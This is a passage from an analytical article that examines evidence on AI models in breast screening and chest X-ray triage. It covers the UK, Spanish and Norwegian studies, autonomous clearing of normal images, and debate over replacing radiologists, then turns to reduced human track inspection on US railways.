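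This strict count includes later cancers, which lowers every reader's score. The model's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. The model flagged 91% of the cancers that the original screening had caught and 25% of the later ones. It also raised about 1,000 more false alarms than the first reader (its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%), so part of its higher sensitivity comes from a looser threshold.

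Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader's verdict with the model's, while keeping the first reader's. Together, the first reader and the model flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two human readers had flagged.

Both pairs contain the same first reader, so the first reader missed all 271 of these cancers. The published detection rates imply that the first reader also missed roughly 80 others that the second reader and the model both caught. By that estimate, the first reader missed about 1,127 cancers, of which the second reader caught about 120 (11%) and the model about 310 (28%).

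The model was thus a better partner for the first reader than a second person was, but it still missed many of the same cancers as the first reader. It flagged nearly 90% of the cancers that the first reader flagged and only 28% of those that the first reader missed. The formula for two checkers gives a correlation of about 0.6. Both missed 41% of all the cancers, compared with the 26% expected if they had had the same miss rates but their misses had been independent. The correlation between the two human readers was higher still, perhaps 0.8, if second readers' sensitivity for all cancers was close to the 46% that Kelly and colleagues report for invasive ones.

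Everyone misses a tumour that has not yet grown, so a correlation of 0.6 does not mean that the model has learned human habits. Another cause of the figure for two people is that, at four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, much as the nurses in the "primed" double-checks shared information. A second reader who could not see that decision might have caught some of the 231.

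The 231 cancers are also flags rather than diagnoses, because Kelly and colleagues counted them before arbitration. Some of the flags may have been correct by chance. The model flagged 5.7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 64 of the 1,125 women with later cancers for reasons unrelated to the cancer. It flagged about 280 of them in all. When it flagged a woman who went on to have an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the actual lesion only 58% of the time. However, the count leaves out any cancer that only the model detected and that was not diagnosed within 39 months, because the study treats that woman as healthy and the flag as a false alarm.

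As in Stockholm, the swap led to some cancers being missed, but more were found overall. Of the 40 cancers that only the two people flagged, 35 were invasive or high-grade in situ cancers, the kinds most likely to cause harm. The counts don't show whether the 40 had a feature in common. If they did, every service using this model would tend to miss cancers with that feature.

Readers compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, while the model uses only the current images. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, the model recommended recall for 7.1% and the first reader for 11.8%, and both detected about the same number of cancers. At later screenings, the model recommended more recalls than the readers did.

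Kelly and colleagues calculated that the swap would save 32% of reading time, after allowing for the extra arbitrations. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The fall was less than half because two people still had to read the images of about 9,000 women that the model could not process. Arbitration readings, which take about five times as long as ordinary ones, rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. This rise would be expected if people and models raise false alarms about different women, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison in which only 13% of their false alarms overlapped. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so the swap could save radiographers' time while giving radiologists more work.

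### A threshold that no longer fitted

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the same model at 12 London sites in two of the five services. It assessed 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in, without affecting anyone's care.

The researchers set a threshold for each service using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the model was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recommended it for 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the model's recall rate to be within two percentage points of the first reader's, so they raised the thresholds. The model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the rate at the second service was still more than four points above the first reader's.

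The model still recognised cancer as well as before. Given one breast with a cancer that screening had caught and one without cancer, it scored the cancerous one higher about 98% of the time on both the old and new images. But the old thresholds no longer divided the scores sensibly.

Equipment was one likely reason. Among the stored images, the model recommended recalling 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic machine. The older machine had supplied 77,840 of the examinations and the newer one only 4,692, so a threshold that suited the whole collection mostly suited the older machine. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women since 2016, especially at one of the services, which widened the gap between them and the model.

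This distribution shift was easy to notice because it produced too many flags, and a service can count flags within days. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. One of the two London services found only 23 cancers during the silent trial. On average, a model that misses 9% of such cancers would miss two of them, and one that had deteriorated to missing 20% would miss four or five. A service that saw three misses could not tell whether its model had deteriorated.

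Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing a model with human readers to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers caught at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The estimate is for comparisons within a single group of women, such as one ethnic group, but the arithmetic is the same for a single site. A service that screens 25,000 women a year would need five to seven months to gather that many examinations, and longer for each machine or group of women checked separately. Interval cancers take up to three years to appear.

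In the meantime, a service has to rely on the recall rate, as the researchers did. Nobody could know at the time how many cancers the London reset would have caused the model to miss. It would be more dangerous if a new machine lowered the model's scores, because recalls would fall and managers might well mistake this for an improvement.

### What arbitrators did with the model's flags

A woman benefits from a model flagging an additional cancer only if the arbitrators agree to recall her. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this step with the same Google model. They started with 50,000 women from two London services that had also supplied images to Kelly and colleagues, and 45,602 remained after exclusions. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each service's usual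 rules. The two opinions in each case came either from two people or from one person and the model. The model's opinion consisted of boxes around suspicious areas, with no score or explanation.

The table gives the share of cancers that each pair flagged before arbitration, and the share still marked for recall after it.

| Cancers | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and model, before | Person and model, after |
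|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, one human reader and the model had flagged about 70 more cancers than two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was about nine, which could be due to chance. The model was promising because it might catch cancers years earlier, but arbitration removed almost all of that gain.

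The arbitrators dismissed 2,307 of the model's 3,124 false alarms, and after arbitration specificity was slightly higher with the model (96.8%) than with two human readers (96.5%). But the arbitrators also dismissed 93 cancers that the model had flagged, 80 of which were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening round.

The cancers that a model adds are mostly ones that a person has looked at and missed. Arbitration shows the same image to two more people, who are likely to have the same difficulty, so the final stage brings back the overlap in human misses that the model was meant to reduce. NHS readers describe what looked wrong in notes and sketches that the arbitrators see, but the model can only draw a box. About 93% of the women whose cases went to arbitration were healthy, so an arbitrator who sees nothing suspicious in the box has good reason to dismiss it.

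The model's marks were often no help to the arbitrators. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. The model had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, the cancer along with other areas in 20, and only one of several cancers in four. In the other 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still decided against recall. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the model. Readers may have seen no change since the earlier mammogram and known that the model had not used it.

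The faintness of the cancers probably explains most of the loss at arbitration, and the model's lack of reasons a smaller part. Arbitrators dropped about 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that two people had flagged, even though people's flags came with notes, and 75% of those that a person and the model had flagged. Warren and colleagues did not test a model that gives reasons, so the size of the smaller part is a guess. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, call for work on explanations and on readers' trust. After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the model, the second-lowest of five options.

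The Stockholm trial also shows signs that people discount the model's opinion. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, consensus discussion led to the recall of 57% of the women whom two radiologists had flagged but 39% of those whom one radiologist and the model had flagged, even though recalls in the second group found far more cancers. One remedy that Warren and colleagues mention is to send the cases that the model flags most confidently straight to recall. This would catch some of the cancers now missed, but it would give the model a decision that people now make.

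How much arbitration the model adds also depends on local rules. One London service arbitrates only when its two readers disagree, and the model raised its arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. The other already arbitrates every flagged case, and its arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125.

### Images that never reached the model

The third study, GEMINI, kept both human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation, held at the screening service in Aberdeen in 2023. Mia, a model from the company Kheiron, also analysed each mammogram. Its result stayed hidden unless it flagged a woman whom the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers then looked at her mammogram again with the model's marks visible.

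The reviewers carried out 1,345 of these reviews, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that ordinary reading had found. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. More than half of the cases they dismissed were dismissed because the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to ordinary arbitration, where people decided not to recall the women, so a mark on the image with no explanation can sometimes change a reader's mind. The instruction from de Vries and colleagues to recall women even for subtle changes may also have helped. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not available.

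The model read the mammograms of 10,889 (63%) of the 17,153 women eligible for the evaluation. The images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached it because old software logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and images from those sessions did not go to the model. Another 1,260 examinations (10.4% of the remainder) fell outside the model's permitted use, which required exactly one image of each of the four standard views.

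The software fault did not undermine the study, since cancer and recall rates were almost the same among the women it affected and the others. Nor did it harm the women, because two people were reading every mammogram anyway. If the service had already replaced its second reader with the software, nearly 5,000 women would have had one reading instead of two, unless someone noticed and found another reader.

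If the screening software treats the absence of a flag as a pass, an image the model never received looks the same as one it read and found nothing in. A safe procedure therefore has to record that the model read each image, and hold back the woman's result until either the model or a second person has read her images. NHS systems were some way from this when Kelly and colleagues studied them. The national screening software could not take in a model's results automatically, and eight of the nine services they interviewed still relied on paper, partly because staff valued it as a safeguard against sending the wrong result.

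The reserve of human readers need not be large. The Aberdeen model did not read 6,252 examinations, or about 200 a week. At roughly a minute each, second readings of these would take a little over three hours a week. If the model failed completely, the service would need about 550 second readings a week, which would take about nine hours. But only accredited readers can do this work, and they have to be free in the week the fault occurs. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028, so a service that adopted a model because it was short of readers may have nobody in reserve.

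The share of images that a model cannot read varies with the product and the service. The Google model excluded 8.7% of the London women for reasons such as breast implants or extra images, whereas the model in Sweden's MASAI trial failed on less than 1%. These exclusions are predictable, so a service can staff for them, but they reduce the benefit. De Vries and colleagues prefer an arrangement in which the model replaces the second reader only when the model and the first reader both classify a woman as healthy. They calculate that this would cut readings by up to 31% among women whose images the model read. Across all 17,153 women in Aberdeen, the saving would have been about 20%.

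Aberdeen also had trouble with its threshold. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the model before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds from older local images. The model flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. The service put off all changes to its mammography machines during the seven-month study, which a hospital could not do indefinitely.

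A much larger NHS trial, EDITH, is now recruiting to test whether these arrangements work. The NHS will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Cambridgeshire was the first of 30 planned sites to start, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The trial has three groups, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). In one, two people read the mammograms; in another, a model replaces the second reader; in the third, a model sorts women by risk to decide whether one or two people should read their mammograms.

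In the EDITH trial, two people read a woman's images when a model cannot, but the researchers still count her in her assigned group. The results will therefore include the model's failures, and the researchers will report failure and arbitration rates separately. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a settling-in period at each centre, during which two people continue to read every mammogram while staff check that the model is working as expected.

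The trial assigns one model to each centre at random, so a single product's blind spot will not affect all 30 centres. Towards the end, the researchers will run the competing models on a shared set of mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. This matters because Siemens made 16% of Britain's screening machines, but only 0.9% of the images used to train the Google model came from Siemens machines. The same data could show whether different models miss the same cancers, and therefore how much protection a service would get from using two. People will still make the final decision at arbitration in EDITH, so they may overrule some of the models' best flags, as happened in the London study. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment runs until November 2028, and the three-year follow-up will not finish until late 2031.

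## Medical images that no person reads

In Stockholm, New South Wales, the MASAI trial and the British studies, at least one person looked at every mammogram. Some hospitals and developers now want a model to clear the images it scores lowest without a person reading them. Those patients would get a normal result, and radiologists would read only the rest.

A missed abnormality is more serious when no person reads the image, because no one else can catch it. But the model's task is also easier, because it only has to pick out the images that are safest to call normal and can leave every doubtful one to a person.

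### The Córdoba trial

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested the idea in the breast screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's summary, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the paired trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without a model. In the other, the Transpara model scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the model's help.

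| | Standard double reading | Model clears scores 1–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The 30 additional cancers must have been found in the third of examinations that radiologists still read, since leaving an image unread can't detect a cancer. Radiologists had the model's help with these examinations, and cancers were more common among them, at about 2.1% compared with 0.8% overall. A programme could give radiologists the same help and still have someone read every image.

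The model strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. The model had cleared 11 of those 24, and the other 13 went to radiologists, who missed them despite the model's help. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the model to 54 missed without it. This leaves out the 13 that radiologists missed with the model's help. Including them makes the comparison 24 to 54, which still favours the model strategy.

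The researchers know about the 11 only because two radiologists also read those images under the standard strategy. By ScreenPoint's percentages, ten of them were flagged by only one of the two radiologists, so most were probably subtle. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the reduction in reading for each technique, which implies that the model cleared about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations. The known misses therefore come to about 19 per 100,000 cleared ordinary mammograms and 98 per 100,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. Eleven cancers are too few for a firm comparison, but a programme switching to tomosynthesis should not assume that results from ordinary mammograms will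 apply.

The model strategy recalled about 220 more women, an increase of 14.8%. Allegretto reports that its recall rate was non-inferior to the standard one, but this can't be right if the margin was a 5% relative increase, as OncoDaily states. The strategy also found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones, which raises the same question about overdiagnosis as MASAI.

Nobody has counted the cancers that both strategies missed. As in ScreenTrustCAD, the paired design can't compare interval cancers between strategies. Following up the 19,917 women whose examinations the model cleared would still show how many later developed cancer.

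### A million Norwegian examinations

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) includes that follow-up. The researchers ran a model from the Berlin company Vara on stored images from 1,017,208 examinations at ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time, and the researchers knew which women had cancer found at screening or within the next two years. They ranked the examinations by the model's score and counted the cancers in the examinations that the model would have cleared at different thresholds. The table shows their counts as cancers per 100,000 examinations screened.

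| Share the model clears | Cancers radiologists found that the model would clear | Interval cancers the model would clear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 34 |
| 70% | 11 | 61 |
| 80% | 20 | 82 |
| 90% | 42 | 110 |
| *All cancers in the study* | *588* | *178* |

The only additional cancers missed would be ones that radiologists had found, because the programme had already missed the interval cancers with two people reading the images. If the model cleared 70% of examinations, the number of missed cancers would rise by 6%, from 178 to about 189 per 100,000, and sensitivity would fall from 76.7% to 75.3%. Clearing 90% would add four times as many missed cancers as clearing 70%.

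A programme might make up for these missed cancers by spending some of the saved time on the images that the model scores as most suspicious. At the 70% threshold, the model would have cleared 107 cancers that radiologists found. The 3% of examinations with the highest scores included 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had scored 226 of those as negative. The programme would find as many cancers as before if a further look caught 107 of the 344, or 31%. A further look might not catch that many. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators recalled only about a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers that a person and a model had flagged.

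The 107 cancers were not all subtle. Radiologists in Norway score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion), and both had given 12 of these cancers a 3 or more. Hovda and colleagues say the model should most likely have scored these 12 higher. They amount to only about one per 100,000 examinations, but two people independently found each of them suspicious, and they would have been missed if no one had read the images. By contrast, 40 of the 107 had a 1 from one radiologist and a 2, "probably benign", from the other.

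Among the invasive cancers in this group whose appearance was recorded, two-thirds were plain masses or asymmetries. Such findings are often benign, and radiologists rely on earlier mammograms to judge them. By contrast, the cancers that the model scored highest most often appeared as spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from them.

Hovda and colleagues excluded 4,317 examinations that led to a recall for symptoms or technically inadequate images. That is about 420 per 100,000, some 40 times the number of cancers missed at the 70% threshold. The study therefore can't show whether the model would have cleared a blurred or badly positioned image. Radiologists routinely check image quality, so a programme without one needs another way to do it. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues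 call automated checks of image quality a necessary step before any programme adopts their approach.

### Permission in Europe, and how to notice a failure

In September 2026, Vara announced that it had the first product CE-certified to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. A CE mark indicates that a product complies with the relevant European Union law. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers organised breast screening. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the model doesn't clear, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

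The certification also relies on a monitoring system that sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography machines. This system could catch drift like that seen by Kelly and colleagues in London, where a model suddenly flagged too many women. It would have more trouble detecting that a model scores one type of cancer too low, because the share of images cleared would hardly change.

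Interval cancers would not reveal the problem quickly either. A programme that screens 100,000 women would have about 178 interval cancers, and that number typically varies by 13 in either direction by chance, which is more than the 11 cancers missed at the 70% threshold. A small audit would not help much. For every 100,000 examinations the Norwegian model cleared, about 15 showed cancers that radiologists had found, so radiologists who read a random 10,000 cleared examinations would expect to find one or two.

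### Chest X-rays

A product for chest X-rays got its CE mark before one for mammograms, even though a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions and a mammogram is mainly a search for one disease. Oxipit made the product, ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink may report and sign off adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings. It sends the rest to a radiologist, with any of the 75 findings it can detect marked on the image.

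*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of models that clear normal chest X-rays. In a Danish test of ChestLink by Plesner and colleagues, the model missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Of the 130 X-rays it would have signed off, one in 13 was abnormal. The test used hospital patients, most of whom had something wrong, so that share would be much smaller among healthy people.

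The review concludes that these models are ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger was a Russian study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, with Vasilev as first author. By the review's counts, the model cleared 55% of the X-rays, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. That would mean 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. Perhaps every X-ray that the model did not clear was counted as abnormal, in which case the counts can't measure false alarms.

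*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, similar to Kelly and colleagues' London trial. Over 12 months, a different product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but for a patient whose X-ray the model has cleared, the risk is 0.25%, or one in 400.

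That figure depends on what experts consider significant. Radiologists' reports appeared to disagree with the model on about 6% of the X-rays it called normal. Many of these apparent disagreements came from mistakes by the software that sorted the reports, and experts judged only 31 of the others to be significant. The trial's figure also excludes anything that both the radiologist and the model missed.

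Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that in a 2024 Danish study, a model could have reported more than 20% of chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists make in current practice. Plesner wanted a prospective test before widespread use. Storey and colleagues have since found a similar share in a silent trial, where the model ran on live cases but doctors didn't see its results. Such a trial can't show what doctors do when they have only the model's report.

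A clinic in Singapore gets much of the speed while keeping the radiologist's check. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes the clinic's programme, which began in January 2025. If the model classifies an X-ray as normal, the patient's doctor can look at it and act at once, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. Patients wait less, but radiologists have just as much work, so this approach won't help a hospital that has too few of them.

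### Findings that nobody listed

The 75 findings cover about 90% of the abnormalities that radiologists see daily, according to DOTmed. ChestLink may still hold back some X-rays that show the other 10%, because it clears only those it scores as normal with high confidence, and an unfamiliar shadow may lower that confidence even if it matches nothing on the list. A hospital needs to know how often this happens, but a study scored only on listed diseases doesn't measure it.

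Suppose researchers test a model on 10,000 X-rays, of which 2,000 show a disease on the researchers' list and 200 show only an abnormality that is not on it. The model clears 3,000 X-rays, including 20 with a listed disease and 100 with only an unlisted abnormality. The researchers label every X-ray that shows nothing on the list as normal, so they count those 100 as correctly cleared and report a sensitivity of 99%. If a radiologist had instead recorded every abnormality, the measured sensitivity would be 94.5%, with 120 misses among the cleared X-rays instead of 20.

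This scoring also favors models that miss unlisted abnormalities. A model that flagged all 200 unlisted cases would be counted as raising 200 false alarms, so its specificity would be lower than that of a model that cleared them. To measure how many unlisted abnormalities a model misses, researchers have to compare its results with radiologists' full reports, as Storey and colleagues did. The studies reviewed by Vasilev and colleagues defined "abnormal" using anywhere from 9 to 75 categories, and some did not specify the number.

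*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition of "normal", and that a normal X-ray for a young, healthy person may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. The right report also depends on why the doctor asked for the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who has read the request can recommend the scan, but a model given only the image lacks the information to do so.

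Mammograms can also have incidental findings, such as calcium in the arteries of the breast, which researchers have linked to a higher risk of heart attack and stroke. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers Find Mammogram Notification May Help Identify Undiagnosed Coronary Artery Disease* (2026) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial at Mount Sinai in New York, in which telling women about this calcium led to more follow-up consultations and more diagnoses of previously unknown coronary artery disease. In the Norwegian study, clearing such a mammogram would count as correct if the woman had no breast cancer.

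Developers can build a tool to detect an additional finding once they know it matters. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* describes a separate tool that detects arterial calcium, with sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 88% in the company's testing. A programme could run it on every mammogram, including those that no radiologist opens. This approach can detect only findings that someone has thought to build a tool for.

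Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who no longer see normal images regularly will become less confident in calling an image normal, and that trainees will miss practice they need. They suggest giving radiologists a random selection of the X-rays that the model has cleared, which would also replace some of the audits that hospitals lose when nobody reads those images. For now, UK hospitals can't let a model clear X-rays that no person reads, because radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the report.

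### The argument over New York's public hospitals

Mitchell Katz, chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, has proposed that a model read mammograms and X-rays first and that radiologists check only the ones it flags as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. His organisation runs 11 hospitals and is the largest public hospital system in the United States. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said at a forum in March 2026. Katz expects major savings and sees a chance to give more women access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said the change would be "a game-changer".

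David Lubarsky, chief executive of the nearby Westchester Medical Center network, told the forum that the network's model outperforms people. He said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about three times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because breast cancer is rare. In the Norwegian study, calling every mammogram negative would have been wrong only 77 times in 10,000.

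Lubarsky's figure of three in 10,000 also means little without the length of follow-up. It would be an excellent result if it includes cancers that appeared after the examination, but unremarkable if it doesn't. Of the Norwegian examinations that the model would have cleared at the 70% threshold, about 1.5 in 10,000 showed a cancer that radiologists found at the time. Adding the cancers that appeared over the next two years raises this to about ten in 10,000. Among women whom two radiologists had not recalled, the rate of interval cancers was about 18 in 10,000.

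Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt to let models read images alone would immediately lead to patient harm and death. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, also questioned the savings. Radiologists' pay is less than 1% of that system's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the system faces a projected deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also said the technology is not ready and that lawyers and legislators would resist the change.

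Suhail is right that some patients would be harmed, since even a good model misses some cancers that radiologists would have found. The Norwegian figures suggest that these would be few compared with the cancers radiologists already miss. But the figures come from one product in a programme with two readers, whereas American hospitals usually have one radiologist read a mammogram. A single reader misses more cancers than two do, so the model would compare more favourably in America.

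Katz's plan also differs from the Córdoba trial in the number of radiologists. In Córdoba, two radiologists read every examination that the model did not clear, and they found the additional cancers in those examinations. A hospital that clears images to save money and has one radiologist check the rest can't assume that it will find more cancers.

Katz sees New York State's regulations as the barrier to reading images without a radiologist, and he wants hospital leaders to press for a change. Hospitals would also need a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for this use. ScreenPoint says that the FDA has cleared Transpara only as an aid to physicians, and that decisions about a patient should not be based on its analysis alone. If Vara's mammography certificate was the first in the world, the FDA had cleared no equivalent product by September 2026. For chest X-rays,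 the FDA has given Aidoc's First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which is not clearance to sell it, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read drafts a preliminary report, which is a smaller role than Katz proposes for AI.

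## Track inspection on American railways: fewer human inspections, more machine measurement

American railways recently won the kind of rule change that Katz's plan for New York's hospitals would need. Since 1971, federal rules have required a qualified inspector to look at busy or fast main lines twice a week, on foot or from a truck with retractable rail wheels. In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration, the national safety regulator, agreed to let railways halve the number of these inspections if they also ran measuring machines over the track.

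The machines use lasers and cameras on a locomotive or rail car, mainly to measure track geometry: the distance between the rails (the gauge), their relative height, their alignment and their curvature. Software compares each measurement with a fixed limit rather than classifying images. The case matters for vision models because a regulator has specified in numbers how much human visual inspection a machine may replace, and because these machines do not measure most of what a track inspector looks for.

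Machines measure track geometry more accurately than human inspectors do. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), a report to Congress, puts the machine's error in measuring gauge at 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools is likely to be accurate only to within an eighth of an inch, and an inspector in a truck can easily see only the larger deviations.

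### What the railways asked for and what they got

The Association of American Railroads, the trade group for the large freight railways, applied for the change in April 2025. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request in a waiver letter. The table compares the request with the waiver. The proposed limits come from Norfolk Southern (2025), one of those railways, which gave them in a comment supporting the request.

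| | Request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe one | 48 hours | At once |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 4 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe ones per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to the old schedule | After two months in a row over a limit | From the following week |

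Federal rules sort track into classes by top allowed speed, and faster classes have tighter geometry limits. A geometry defect is a condition that would put the track in a lower class, and a severe defect would lower it by two or more classes. Railways must "protect" each defect, for example by repairing it or slowing trains over it.

A qualified person still reviews the machine's measurements and may discard those that are clearly errors. The rest count as defects, which someone must then measure on the ground. The 24-hour period starts when the reviewer validates the data, not when the machine passes over the track. The agency requires a prompt review but sets no deadline, so trains could run over a defect for more than a day without the railway breaking the rule.

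A railway that exceeds either limit must go back to two visual inspections a week until its figures recover. It may divide its lines into groups, so that only the group that exceeded a limit has to go back. The letter also forbids a railway from imposing a speed restriction just before a machine run and lifting it afterwards without making repairs. Whether a flaw counts as a defect depends on the permitted speed, so the restriction would reduce the number of defects recorded.

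The waiver lasts five years, and the agency will consider further cuts in visual inspections after the first.

### What the test programmes showed

The first trial began in 2018 on 1,348 miles of BNSF track, used mostly for coal, in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program To Evaluate Automated Track Inspection* (2018) sets out a plan to cut visual inspections from two a week to one a week and then to two a month. At each stage, BNSF had to meet a stricter target for defects per 100 miles or revise the programme. BNSF also planned to photograph the track in the later stages, but only to supplement its inspectors.

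Five other large railways followed. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, several of them never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their programmes could not show what happens when people look less often. Norfolk Southern did reduce them for 18 months, on 1,042 miles between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio, while its machines covered the track at least three times a month.

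| Phase | Required visual inspections | Geometry defects per 100 miles | Share of defects found in special trackwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | Two a week | 0.11 | 75% |
| Next 3 months | One a week | 0.04 | 81% |
| Last 12 months | Two a month | 0.02 | 89% |

Norfolk Southern concludes that track got safer as required human inspections became less frequent. The fall in geometry defects is weak evidence for this, because a railway that measures its track three times a month and repairs what it finds should have fewer defects over time, regardless of what its inspectors do. The waiver, however, requires only one machine run a month. The track was also unusually good to begin with. The company puts the industry average at 5.91 defects per 100 miles, more than 50 times its own rate in the first phase.

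Machines can't fully check special trackwork, which means switches and places where tracks cross. Norfolk Southern argues that inspectors are using their freed time well because a rising share of the defects they find is in special trackwork. But that share could also rise because inspectors are missing more defects on ordinary track.

The regulator's own inspectors provide better evidence. They checked the test track separately and recorded fewer visual defects as the programme went on, and Norfolk Southern's patrol schedule could not directly affect how thoroughly they looked. However, they visited less often than the railway's staff, and the test covered only one stretch of one railway.

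The test may also have reduced human attention to the track by less than the schedule implies. Required inspections fell by about three-quarters, but the hours inspection crews occupied the track fell only from 1,841 in the first phase to 1,531 in the last, a drop of 17% if those figures cover equal periods. A railway that used the waiver to employ fewer inspectors would be making a different change from the one tested.

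The results did not settle the argument. A working group of the regulator's advisory committee, which includes railways and unions, met 11 times without agreeing. In 2022 the regulator refused Norfolk Southern's request to expand its programme. A federal appeals court later called the regulator's reasons for refusing BNSF "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology.

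### What track inspectors notice

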